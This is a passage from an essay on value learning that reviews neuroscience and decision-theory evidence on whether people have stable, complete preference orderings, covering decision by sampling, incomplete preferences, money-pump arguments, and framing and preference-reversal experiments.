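Brain interventions have given mixed results. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, electrical stimulation experiments causally link the offer values represented in the orbitofrontal cortex to choices. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to switch off a related area, which made the animals' exchange rate between juices change erratically. But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of damaging or inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex as conflicting, and *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect from inactivating its medial part.

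### Evidence against a common currency

Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain usually computes values in order to choose, though they do not deny that it can compute them. Experimenters infer an option's value from what the animal chooses, so anything else that influences choice, such as attention, arousal or the vigour of a movement, will also correlate with value. Most orbitofrontal neurons show no relationship with value, and among those that do, some fire more as value rises and others fire less. When an experiment has only three or four options, neurons that encode each option's identity rather than its value could produce this pattern by chance.

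Hayden and Niv also question whether each signal represents the value of a single option. In an early experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that the neurons encode the result of a comparison rather than a value used to make it. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* offers another explanation for part of the evidence. Offer value cells adjust their sensitivity to the range of values available, but changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences. Some later stage must therefore correct for the adjustment, so firing rates can depend on the available options while preferences stay stable.

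Hayden and Niv propose a more direct test. If neurons encode value, two pictures that each promise 0.05 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one picture that promises 0.10 ml, even if the animal has never seen that pair together. To their knowledge, nobody had run this test.

They propose instead that brains learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In the well-known actor-critic algorithm, the critic predicts how much reward to expect from the current situation as a whole. The actor has a tendency to take each action, which rises when the action leads to more reward than the critic predicted and falls when it leads to less. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always pulls the third lever, which earns as much juice as any policy could, but its tendencies don't show that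 the fourth lever is just as good or that the second is better than the first. An observer could say that it prefers the third lever to the others, but would find no ordering among the other three.

People sometimes behave as though they had learned in this way. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues taught participants which of two options won them money more often and, separately, which of two others lost them money less often. Participants then chose between the worse winning option and the better losing one. They tended to pick the losing option, although it could never win them anything. It had been the right choice in its pair, and they seem to have remembered that instead of its value.

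Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, tested whether monkeys choose by comparing the total values of options or by comparing their attributes separately. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery, with a separate coloured bar showing each attribute. The colour determined the code, which was whether a taller bar meant better or worse. If a monkey first worked out the total value of each drink, it should have struggled when the two bars for one drink used different codes. Instead, accuracy dropped when the codes differed between the drinks for both attributes, as expected if the monkey compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability. Of the 322 neurons recorded, only about 10% at any moment encoded the combined value of the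 chosen drink, while 20–30% encoded a single attribute. When a monkey looked at one attribute, neurons tracked its value minus the value of the same attribute for the other drink.

Yet a simple sum of sweetness and probability, suitably weighted, described the same monkeys' choices well. The two findings are compatible because the order of the arithmetic makes no difference. Write s and p for the weighted sweetness and probability of drinks A and B:

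(s_A + p_A) − (s_B + p_B) = (s_A − s_B) + (p_A − p_B)

A monkey choosing between two drinks could add up the values of each drink's attributes and compare the totals, or it could compare the drinks on each attribute and add up the differences. Both methods lead to the same choices, and with either one the monkey chooses as if it had a complete and transitive ordering, but only the first method computes a value for each drink.

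*Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a systematic review, still lists the dispute over whether the brain computes values as unresolved. The dispute matters less for value learning than it might seem, because computed values may change, for example after a meal, and people may choose consistently even if their brains compute no values. Experiments on choices between juices also don't show that anyone already has a value for a history in which Nadia breaks her promise to Leo.

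### Decision by sampling

In *Does the brain calculate value?* (2011), Vlaev, Chater and colleagues sort theories of choice by how much they rely on internal values. In value-first theories, such as expected utility theory, the brain gives each option a value that does not depend on the alternatives, then picks the option with the highest value. Other theories keep a scale of value but let the alternatives affect the result, for example by adding anticipated regret about the option not taken. Comparison-only theories have no scale of value. Vlaev and colleagues liken the mind in these theories to a balance that tips towards the heavier object but cannot show what either object weighs.

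Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, developed a theory of this last kind. It assumes that people can recall a few examples, judge which of two amounts is larger, and keep count. In a 2009 review, also called *Decision by Sampling*, Stewart gives the example of someone who considers a gain of £12 and thinks of the sums £1, £5, £33, £45 and £82. £12 is more than two of the five, so its subjective value is 2/5. Had the person thought of £2, £3, £6, £9 and £40, it would have been 4/5. The person works out the value of £12 from the sample instead of looking it up, and the value lasts only as long as the sample.

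To choose between a 20% chance of £4,000 (option A) and a 25% chance of £3,000 (option B), a person repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick an attribute of one option at random, such as the £3,000 in B.
2. Pick something to compare it with, from the other attributes on offer or from memory, such as a remembered £2,000.
3. Judge which is better.
4. If the option's attribute wins, as it does here, add one to that option's counter.
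5. Choose an option once its counter is far enough ahead. Otherwise, start again.

The samples come from experience, so a person's choices depend on the world they live in. Stewart and colleagues examined payments into British bank accounts and found many small sums and few large ones. A rise from £100 to £200 therefore passes more remembered sums than a rise from £900 to £1,000, and so feels larger. Economists usually describe this with a utility curve that flattens as money increases, but in this model people have no such curve in their heads. Small payments out of the accounts were even more common than small payments in, which would explain why a loss feels larger than a gain of the same size. Stewart reports that the full model, without any parameters fitted to the data, predicted the majority's preference in all 16 choices in a well-known set of choices between gambles.

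The model also shows how easily an observer could mistake such a process for a utility function. Suppose that all comparison values come from one unchanging stock of memories, that A's attributes win a share p_A of their comparisons, and that B's win a share p_B. If the person stops when one counter leads by T, the standard mathematics of random walks gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + (p_B / p_A)^T)

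With shares p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4, and T = 3, the person chooses A about 77% of the time. This choice rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each option's score equal to T times the natural logarithm of its share. A reward model trained on this person's choices could therefore fit them perfectly, even though the person never scored an option. The scores would stop fitting once the person's stock of memories changed.

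Experiments can test how quickly that happens, and the best test so far goes against the theory. In *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin recruited about 1,000 online workers and analysed the answers of 728. Each participant made 60 choices between gambles, with either mostly low or mostly high prizes, and then everyone made the same six test choices. If the theory is right, people who had just seen low prizes should find the larger prizes in the test more impressive and take more risks to win them. The low-prize group took the risky option 45% of the time, compared with 44% for the high-prize group, and the data favoured no effect over an effect by about 12 to 1. Earlier evidence for the effect had also weakened, after some of its original proponents found that their method could not reliably measure what it was supposed to.

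The description did affect choices. Workers new to the site chose the risky option about 60% of the time when the gambles were described as jobs that might not pay, and under 30% of the time when they were described as plain gambles. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people may sample only from long-term memory, with the description affecting which memories come up, or that workers believed doing a job carefully could improve their odds of being paid. If the samples come from long-term memory, preferences would be steadier than the original theory implies, as long as the description stays the same.

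Vlaev and colleagues describe a way to build a stable scale even if people don't have one in their minds. People are poor at saying how loud a tone is but good at saying which of two tones is louder, and a researcher can use enough of these comparisons to construct a scale of about 100 levels that reliably predicts further comparisons. Developers who train reward models on pairs of answers hope to get a similarly reliable scale. But answers to a moral question have no measurable quantity like the physical intensity that keeps comparisons of tones consistent, so the consistency would have to come from the people who judge them.

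### The comparison with grammar

The critics' weaker conclusion was that a person's ordering exists but is hard to write down. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls suggested how a person could have a rule without being able to state it. He compared describing our sense of justice to describing a native speaker's sense of grammar. English speakers know that "a big red car" sounds right and "a red big car" sounds wrong. They can judge sentences that nobody has said before, but few can state the rules they follow, and linguists need elaborate theories to describe them.

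The comparison also suggests a way to learn an unstated rule, by collecting judgements about particular cases and looking for a system that predicts new ones. Value learning does much the same with choices. But if decision by sampling is correct, people would be just as unable to recite a ranking, because they would have none. Their inability to state a ranking therefore doesn't show whether one is stored in the mind.

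Slips are also easier to identify in grammar than in preferences. Speakers agree on most sentences, so if one accepts "a red big car", a linguist can ask twenty others and conclude that the first made a slip. Asking twenty of Nadia's neighbours whether to give up £80 for a promise would not show whether she had made a slip, because they may care about different things. The only check is what Nadia says on other occasions, and her answers may vary with the context. Speakers also have to agree on grammar well enough to understand one another, but Nadia does not have to decide how she ranks two futures that she will never face.

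Rawls noted that people may revise their moral judgements once they see the principles behind them, even if those principles fitted the judgements perfectly. By contrast, a speaker who learns the rule for the order of adjectives still says "a big red car". Nadia might learn that she keeps promises mainly to avoid embarrassment, and decide to keep fewer of them. It would then be unclear whether an AI that had correctly described her earlier judgements had found what she wants or only what she used to do.

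### Whether language models have solved the problem

Language models learn from text full of praise, blame and advice, much as children learn grammar from speech without anyone stating the rules. Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* argued that this had removed much of the difficulty of specifying human values, which in his view researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had treated as a major obstacle to safe AI. When asked whether an outcome was good or bad, GPT-4 gave roughly the answer an ordinary person would in everyday cases. A developer could use such a model to score outcomes without writing down a formula.

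Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Barnett had misread the older argument. They had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to understand what people value. The hard part was to make it pursue those values, and a correct answer to a moral question does not show how the system will act. Barnett's claim, however, was narrower than the one they rejected. He argued only that people now had a usable function for judging outcomes, which they had expected to be very hard to get, and not that GPT-4 cared about human values.

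Barnett seems largely right on that narrower point, at least for familiar cases. It is less clear whether the function would stay accurate if a powerful system searched for outcomes that score highly on it. A model may judge a million ordinary outcomes well and still give a high score to some bizarre one, and such a search is more likely to find that outcome than a person who asks a few questions. The models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, which strengthens the case that machines can learn evaluative concepts but does not settle whether their judgements would remain reliable under that kind of search.

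Better models also do little about disagreement within one person. Ghafouri and colleagues' annotator scored one greeting three different ways, so a model has no way to tell which score to predict. Text is most informative about the judgements, like the grammar, that many writers share. A language model can tell Nadia that breaking a promise to a neighbour is usually wrong and that a sick friend deserves company. But it would need evidence about Nadia to tell whether she ranks keeping the promise above visiting the friend, and she may not have ranked them.

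## Incomplete preferences

Suppose Nadia thinks carefully about whether to keep her promise to Leo or keep her sick friend company. If she ranks neither option above the other and does not find them equally good, she has a preferential gap, so her preferences are incomplete.

A gap in someone's preferences looks much like a tie, because in both cases the person may pick either option, and may pick differently next time. But any improvement to one option breaks a tie, while a slight improvement may leave a gap open. Elliott Thornley (2023) gives an example of each in *There are no coherence theorems*. Someone who doesn't care which of two pots of ten one-dollar bills they get will take whichever pot gains an eleventh bill. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and the return of their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose after somebody adds a dollar to the egg.

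A gap in someone's preferences is also different from ignorance about the outcomes. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would have remained hard even if the student could have predicted exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer.

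Someone who has not yet made up their mind about two options may still have a preference between them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one compared them. A person who has never compared Oslo with Lima has no gap between them if she would prefer Lima as soon as she thought about it. Nadia's preferences could be complete even though she has never considered most pairs of options. But this definition makes gaps harder to observe, because she may always say that she needs more time.

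### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that people have gaps starts from a choice like this one. Nadia is considering two jobs, which she scores for income and for meaning. Job A scores (7, 3) and job B scores (4, 8). A+ is job A with better pay, and scores (8, 3). The argument has four premises:

1. She does not prefer A to B.
2. She does not prefer B to A.
3. She prefers A+ to A.
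4. She does not prefer A+ to B.

If A and B were tied, A+ would be better than B by transitivity, because A+ is better than A. This contradicts premise 4, so A and B are not tied. She also prefers neither, by the first two premises, so the only remaining possibility is that her preferences have a gap between A and B.

Premise 3 is hard to deny, since A+ pays more and is otherwise the same job. The other premises report her own attitudes, which she could be wrong about. The argument also assumes transitivity, which the coffee drinker violated because single grains of sugar were too small to taste. Gustafsson discusses a traveller who seems indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free Austin trip and a Boston trip that costs $1, but who prefers the free Boston trip to the $1 one. One could interpret these attitudes as intransitive ties rather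 than a gap. Gustafsson replies that such ties are as insensitive to small losses as gaps are, so his argument against gaps applies to them too. Either way, no utility function fits the traveller's attitudes, so a value learner has the same problem.

van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that this is one of three similar arguments with the same conclusion, and work out which conditions of rationality each one needs. They also find that such cases need not make rational choice impossible, and arguably threaten it only if the person's preferences are complete. The jobs suggest why. With complete preferences, premises 1 and 2 would make A and B tie, and premise 4 would make B at least as good as A+. Since A+ is better than A, B would then have to be better than A, which contradicts the tie. With a gap there is no contradiction. Offered all three jobs,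 Nadia can take A+ or B, because she prefers nothing on offer to either of them.

### Four readings of the same answers

The philosopher Joseph Raz took two options to be incommensurable when neither is better and a small improvement to one does not make it better than the other. On his reading, neither job is better, they are not equal, and there is no further fact about how they compare. If he is right, a system could not learn how Nadia ranks A and B, because she has no ranking of them.

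Ruth Chang thinks the options can still be comparable. She adds a fourth relation, parity, to the usual three of better, worse and equal. Wang shares her view that people can often resolve such choices by deliberating, and so form a preference they did not have before, even if they learn nothing new about the options. If so, a learner could record Nadia's preference after she deliberated but could not have discovered it earlier.

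John Broome explains this by vagueness. If A's pay rises by a pound at a time, B is clearly better at first and A is clearly better in the end. In between, it may be neither true nor false that A is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. On this view, an AI could learn the clear cases, but there is no sharp boundary between them to learn.

The remaining possibility is that Nadia does prefer one of the jobs but doesn't know which. One of the four premises is then false, though she would sincerely assert them all. Wang calls this a minority view and says most philosophers who work on the question think the difficulty lies in the values themselves. The minority view is the most convenient for value learning, because it implies there is a right answer to find. But if Nadia's choices vary and she can't say what she prefers, it is unclear what evidence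 could reveal that answer. The small-improvement argument can't settle which reading is correct, because she would give the same four answers under every reading.

### Using more than one utility function

Incomplete preferences can still have a precise mathematical structure. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that expected utility theory could do without completeness. His theorem gives a person a utility function that agrees with all their strict preferences. But that function also gives numbers to options with a gap between them, so nobody could tell from the numbers where the gaps are. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions, U:

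x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

They proved that preferences over lotteries have a representation of this kind, with each function giving an expected utility, if the preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness. If all the functions agree on how x and y compare, the person prefers one or is indifferent. If one function ranks x higher and another ranks y higher, the person's preferences have a gap.

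Suppose Nadia thinks that income should count for somewhere between 50% and 70% of a job's value, with meaning making up the rest, and finds every weight in that range equally reasonable. At the two ends of the range, the jobs have these values:

| Job | Income counts for 50% | Income counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|
| A (7, 3) | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| B (4, 8) | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| A+ (8, 3) | 5.5 | 6.5 |

A+ scores higher than A at every weight, so she prefers A+. Which option scores higher depends on the weight when B is compared with A or with A+, so there is a gap in both pairs, as the four premises require. Raising A's income score to 9 would close the gap between A and B. A would then tie with B at a weight of 50% and score higher at every weight above that, so she would prefer A. If A's income score fell to 6, B would score higher at every weight, so she would prefer B.

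Preferences between lotteries can also be incomplete. Gustafsson describes an example of Aumann's in which someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. In between, there may be a range of probabilities over which they prefer neither, rather than an exact probability at which they switch.

The set of weights must not be too wide. If Nadia accepted every weight from 0 to 100%, she would have a gap whenever each job was better in one respect. She could not even rank A above a job that scored 0 for income and 3.1 for meaning. For the same reason, a list of Pareto-optimal options, those that no alternative matches or beats in every respect, reveals little about gaps. In Wang's example, a consumer may have three apples and four oranges, or one apple and seven oranges. Both bundles are Pareto-optimal whether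 the consumer is indifferent between them or has a gap. Whether Nadia has a gap between A and B depends on which weights she accepts as well as on the scores.

The same formula can describe either a preference that Nadia doesn't know she has or a gap in her preferences. In the first case, one weight is correct and the range from 50% to 70% expresses uncertainty about which, so more evidence should narrow it. In the second case, the whole range is the correct answer, and a learner that kept narrowing it would become more confident but less accurate.

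### How an experiment could find a gap

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. They conclude that a utility function can at best approximate what a person prefers. How strongly an experiment supports this conclusion depends on whether its method can distinguish a missing preference between two options from indifference, and from other causes of hesitation.

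Offering someone the same choice repeatedly is not enough to show whether their preferences are incomplete. Nadia may take job A one day and job B the next because she can't compare them, because she values them equally or because she made a mistake. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that, for the same reason, a person who has to choose between incomparable answers can look irrational to an AI that learns from those choices.

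An experimenter could use the small improvement as a test. Suppose Nadia willingly swaps A for B on one occasion and B for A on another, which suggests that she prefers neither. The experimenter then offers her A plus £10 in exchange for B. She would accept if A and B were tied, so refusing would show a gap in her preferences, provided that they are transitive, that £10 matters to her and that swapping is no trouble. Accepting would not rule out a gap, since a person with a gap might pick either option. But a person who picked at random would accept five offers in a row only about 3% of the time, so several rounds would give better evidence than one.

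Another method is to charge a small fee for postponing the decision. Nadia would gain nothing from a delay if the jobs were tied, so she should not pay. She might well pay for time to think if her preferences had a gap, but she might also pay if they were complete and she expected to learn something about the jobs. This method can therefore distinguish a gap from a tie, but not easily from ignorance.

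The experimenter could also let her leave the decision to a coin. She might do so if the jobs were tied, but once either job improves, she should choose that one. If she still wants the coin after one job gains £10, then £50, then £100, the jobs were probably not tied. But she may like the coin for its own sake, perhaps because it spares her the responsibility. She would then rank the toss above both jobs, which conflicts with expected utility theory but not with completeness. Asking whether she would pay to use the coin could help distinguish the two cases, since someone who merely cannot rank the jobs has no obvious reason to pay.

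The simplest method is to let people say that they cannot compare the options, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors could. Researchers then do not have to infer this from choices, but people might give that answer to save effort, or confuse it with "equally good". Rewarding careful answers could make people less likely to use it to save effort, but the confusion would remain, because most people have probably never had a reason to distinguish the two answers.

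### A money pump against gaps

If rational people have no gaps in their preferences, then Nadia's gaps are a mistake that she ought to correct, and an AI has a reason to treat them as unfinished thinking rather than as part of what she wants. But this doesn't settle how she should correct the mistake, since ranking A above B and ranking B above A would both make her preferences complete.

The main argument that rationality requires completeness is a money pump. The simplest version, which Thornley traces to Chang, involves two trades. Nadia has an offer of job A, and a broker offers to swap it for job B at no charge. She doesn't prefer A, so she may accept. The broker then offers to swap B back for A for £100. If the £100 charge doesn't make her prefer B, she may accept this too. She then has job A but £100 less than if she had refused both trades.

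She could equally well have refused either trade, however. Gustafsson calls this a non-forcing money pump, because nothing in her preferences compels her to lose money, and the broker may simply end up exchanging one job for the other. He therefore constructs a longer sequence that is meant to compel her. In this version Nadia knows all the offers in advance, and the broker goes away as soon as she accepts one:

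1. Pay £100 to make the broker go away, and keep A.
2. Pay £200 to make the broker go away, and keep A.
3. Swap A for B at no charge.
4. Swap A for B and pay £100.

If she refuses all four, she keeps A and pays nothing. Gustafsson works backwards from the last offer:

- At the fourth offer, she has a gap between keeping A and taking B for £100, so she might do either.
- At the third, refusing might therefore leave her with B for £100, which is worse than B at no charge. It cannot lead to anything she prefers to B. She should accept.
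- At the second, she is in effect choosing between A minus £200 and B. She has a gap between these too, so she might do either.
- At the first, refusing might therefore leave her with A minus £200, which is worse than A minus £100, and it cannot lead to anything she prefers to A minus £100. She should pay the £100.

The argument assumes that her gap remains if either option becomes slightly worse. It also relies on a rule of precaution, under which she should not refuse an offer if refusing could leave her worse off and could not lead to anything she prefers. The rule may seem odd, since she controls whether she ends up worse off. Gustafsson defends it with the principle that only the options still open to her should affect a choice. By the fourth offer, the free swap is gone, and regretting it would be like finishing a bad meal because it was expensive. It would then not be irrational to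 pay £100 for B. If she paid, her mistake would have been to refuse the free swap. He adds that whether that refusal was rational cannot depend on what she does later, so it was a mistake even if she keeps A.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley answers with a simple policy: Nadia will never choose an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. If she refused to pay £100 at the first offer, she will not pay £200 at the second, and if she refused B at no charge, she will not pay £100 for it. She can now safely refuse the first offer, and will end up with either A or B at no cost.

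Thornley argues that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can reason backwards from them. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. Y is worse than X, so the policy rules it out. Choosing Z would go against her preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then both Y and Z would be worse than X, and she would not have turned down X if she had looked ahead. If she hadn't known what was coming, she might still lose money, but because she lacked information, not because of her preferences.

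Gustafsson considers a similar proposal, that a person must stick to a rule for breaking ties, and finds that it conflicts with his principle that only the remaining options count. He would presumably say the same about Thornley's policy. His objection is convincing when someone honours an old plan that they would now prefer to abandon, but it is weaker here because Nadia has no preference between the two options at the fourth offer. She can choose between them by remembering what she turned down. Gustafsson shows that she would lose money if she ignored the past, but not that she has to ignore it.

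This reply is important because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and the other axioms of expected utility theory assume completeness. Thornley argues against the claim that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have to maximise expected utility, but a person could also follow his policy.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this kind of reply into a formal rule for choosing among whole plans. Nadia may adopt any plan if she prefers no available alternative to its result. The worry is that such rules may remove the gaps in her preferences in practice, since once she has adopted a plan, an observer could describe her as having picked a utility function at random before the first trade and then followed it. The defence is that she could just as well have adopted a different plan. A value learner may therefore observe consistent choices that came from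 an arbitrary starting point. The ordering that fits those choices would correctly describe what Nadia did, but would not show that she had ranked the jobs beforehand.

A more recent argument uses chance in place of trades. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an employer will offer Nadia A+ and a 10% chance that it will offer her A, while B is available in either case. She has a gap between B and each of the others, and plans to choose by tossing a coin. This gives her a 45% chance of A+, a 5% chance of A and a 50% chance of B. She could instead plan to take B whenever the employer offers A, and four times in nine when it offers A+. She would then have a 50% chance of B and a 50% chance of A+. This plan is better because it replaces a 5% chance of A with a 5% chance of A+. However, it treats B as better than A and level with A+, as though she had a complete ordering.

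One reply is that people need not assign probabilities to their own future choices. Even without that reply, the argument would not reveal a ranking that Nadia already had, because the ordering it produces depends on her original habit, which was arbitrary. Suppose she had instead tended to take B only one time in twenty, which is no more or less arbitrary. The improved plan would then be to take A+ whenever the employer offers it, and to choose evenly between A and B otherwise. She would be acting as though B were level with A and worse than A+, which is a different ordering from the one her original habit led to.

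### A case against gaps without a money pump

*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) argues that many apparent gaps in the ranking of options by how good they are, morally or for a person, cannot be real. The argument relies on two main principles. The first, negative dominance, is that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that one lottery is better than another if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

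Their example involves two people and two incomparable lives, but it also works with jobs. Suppose that, for both Nadia and Leo, B is incomparable with A and with A+. Under the first plan, a coin toss gives both of them A if it lands heads and both of them B if it lands tails. Under the second plan, heads gives Nadia A+ and Leo B, while tails gives Nadia B and Leo A. Leo has an even chance of A or B under both plans. Nadia has an even chance of A or B under the first plan, and of A+ or B under the second. The second principle therefore implies that the second plan is better.

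If Nadia gets A+ and Leo gets B, the result is not better than both of them getting A, because Leo's two jobs are incomparable. It is also not better than both getting B, because Nadia's two jobs are incomparable. The same is true if Nadia gets B and Leo gets A. No result of the second plan is better than any result of the first, so by negative dominance the second plan is not better. The two principles therefore contradict each other, and one way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that the jobs are incomparable.

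A defender of gaps could instead give up negative dominance, and the set of utility functions gives a reason to do so. Suppose a third job, C, scores 5.4 for both income and meaning, so it is worth 5.4 at every weight. Job A is worth between 5.0 and 5.8, and job B between 5.2 and 6.0, so Nadia has a gap between C and each of them. But a coin toss between A and B averages 5.5 for both income and meaning, so it is worth 5.5 at every weight. All her utility functions therefore rank the toss above C, although she prefers neither A nor B to C. Negative dominance would forbid her to prefer the toss. It is unclear whether it should, because the toss is worth more than C at every weight she accepts, but afterwards she will have a job that she does not prefer to C.

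## Preferences that change with the context of choice

If Nadia has a gap between two jobs, her preferences don't determine which one she takes. Her choice may instead depend on the order in which she heard about the jobs, or on whether a third job is on the list. Psychologists and economists have found many such influences, some of which affect choices even when people say they have a clear preference. Context dependence takes several forms, and some are compatible with a fixed preference ordering, although critics of value learning cite these findings as evidence that people don't have one.

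### Values, mistakes and preferences formed on the spot

Sometimes the context is part of what a person values. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who would like an apple but takes nothing when there is only one left, because taking the last one would be rude. If there are two apples, she takes one. Her choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference, since she picks nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. Her choices still make sense, because she likes apples but cares more about manners.

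In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about the host from the menu, and so about what staying for tea would be like. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) repeats two similar cases from earlier work. A woman in a small town wants a hat less if the shop has another just like it, because a neighbour could buy the other one. A diner who refuses to order the most expensive dish may order it once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. An observer can interpret all these choices as consistent by describing the options more fully, as Broome did for Maurice's two ways of staying at home.

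In other cases, the context causes a mistake. Suppose Nadia wants the longer-lasting of two light bulbs, but one box gives the lifetime in hours and the other in days, and she picks the wrong one. She had a preference, and the labels led her to act against it.

The context of a choice can also create the preference. Suppose Nadia has never thought about what colour to paint her hall. She sees a blue sample beside a duller blue and decides on blue, but if she had seen a green sample beside a duller green, she would have decided on green. Before she saw the samples, she had no preference for either decision to match or contradict.

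One way to tell these cases apart is to show people both of their choices and ask about them. The dinner guest would stand by both and explain why the last apple is different. Nadia would take back her choice of bulb, whichever box she had read first. With the paint, she might stand by both decisions but be unable to name a difference that matters to her, or she might settle on whichever colour the conversation happened to favour. The test is imperfect, because people can invent reasons and the conversation is itself a context that can influence what they prefer.

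### Choosing a bet and naming its price

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with the same or nearly the same average payout. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone with a single ranking of the bets should ask a higher price for the one they chose.

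The 173 students in the first experiment, who were only imagining the bets, chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to people using different methods for the two tasks. Because a price is an amount of money, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the risks, but not far enough. On average, the students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value and the safe bets 7 cents below. Choosing between two bets has no such obvious starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this account. The larger the possible loss on the long shot compared with the safe bet, the more people chose the safe bet, but the possible losses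 didn't affect which bet they priced higher. The ratio between the two prizes influenced the prices but not the choices. Participants in this experiment named the most they would pay for a bet instead of a selling price, and reversals fell to about half of the cases in which they had chosen the safe bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether careless answers could explain the reversals. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and gives the wrong answer at some fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which students chose the safe bet and priced it higher, and d the share in which they did the same for the long shot. Let b and c be the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The model then implies

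p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment, a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so no value of p fits the data. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

The students also did not seem indifferent. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and 65% of them never used the lowest rating. Their ratings were as high for choices they later reversed as for choices they did not.

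In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. They answered every question three times, and before the final answer the experimenter reminded them of their first two and invited them to reconsider. Eleven still made at least one reversal of the predicted kind. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot all three times. He had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his prices and his choices. An experimenter could have sold him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and bought that back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 points poorer.

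The experimenters explained the inconsistency to all eleven students and pressed them to remove it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing how the inconsistency could lose them points. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they really felt about the bets. The nine who changed an answer may have been correcting a mistake, but making two answers agree doesn't show which of them was wrong, and a student who gives in to a persistent experimenter may be forming a preference on the spot. One of the eleven said he valued a bet differently when he saw it alone, because he wasn't comparing it with anything.

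The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. They controlled for explanations such as weak incentives and misunderstood instructions, but reported in 1979 that reversals were at least as common among people playing for real money as among those who were not.

### Two descriptions of the same outcome

A person might have some reason to treat bids and choices differently, since they are different tasks, but it is harder to justify answering the same question differently because of its wording. In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance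 of saving nobody. Of the 152 students in this group, 72% chose the certain option. For a second group, the certain option was that 400 people would die, and the gamble was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die.

If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they seen the other wording. Researchers in the 2014 Many Labs project repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people across 36 samples and found the same effect at roughly half its original size.

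One objection is that people may not read the two descriptions as equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. On that reading, the first group had a good reason to like the certain option, since more than 200 might survive, and the second had a good reason to avoid it. In his experiments, the effect disappeared when the wording said "exactly". If he is right, the disease problem is weaker evidence about preferences than it seems, because the two groups were considering different outcomes.

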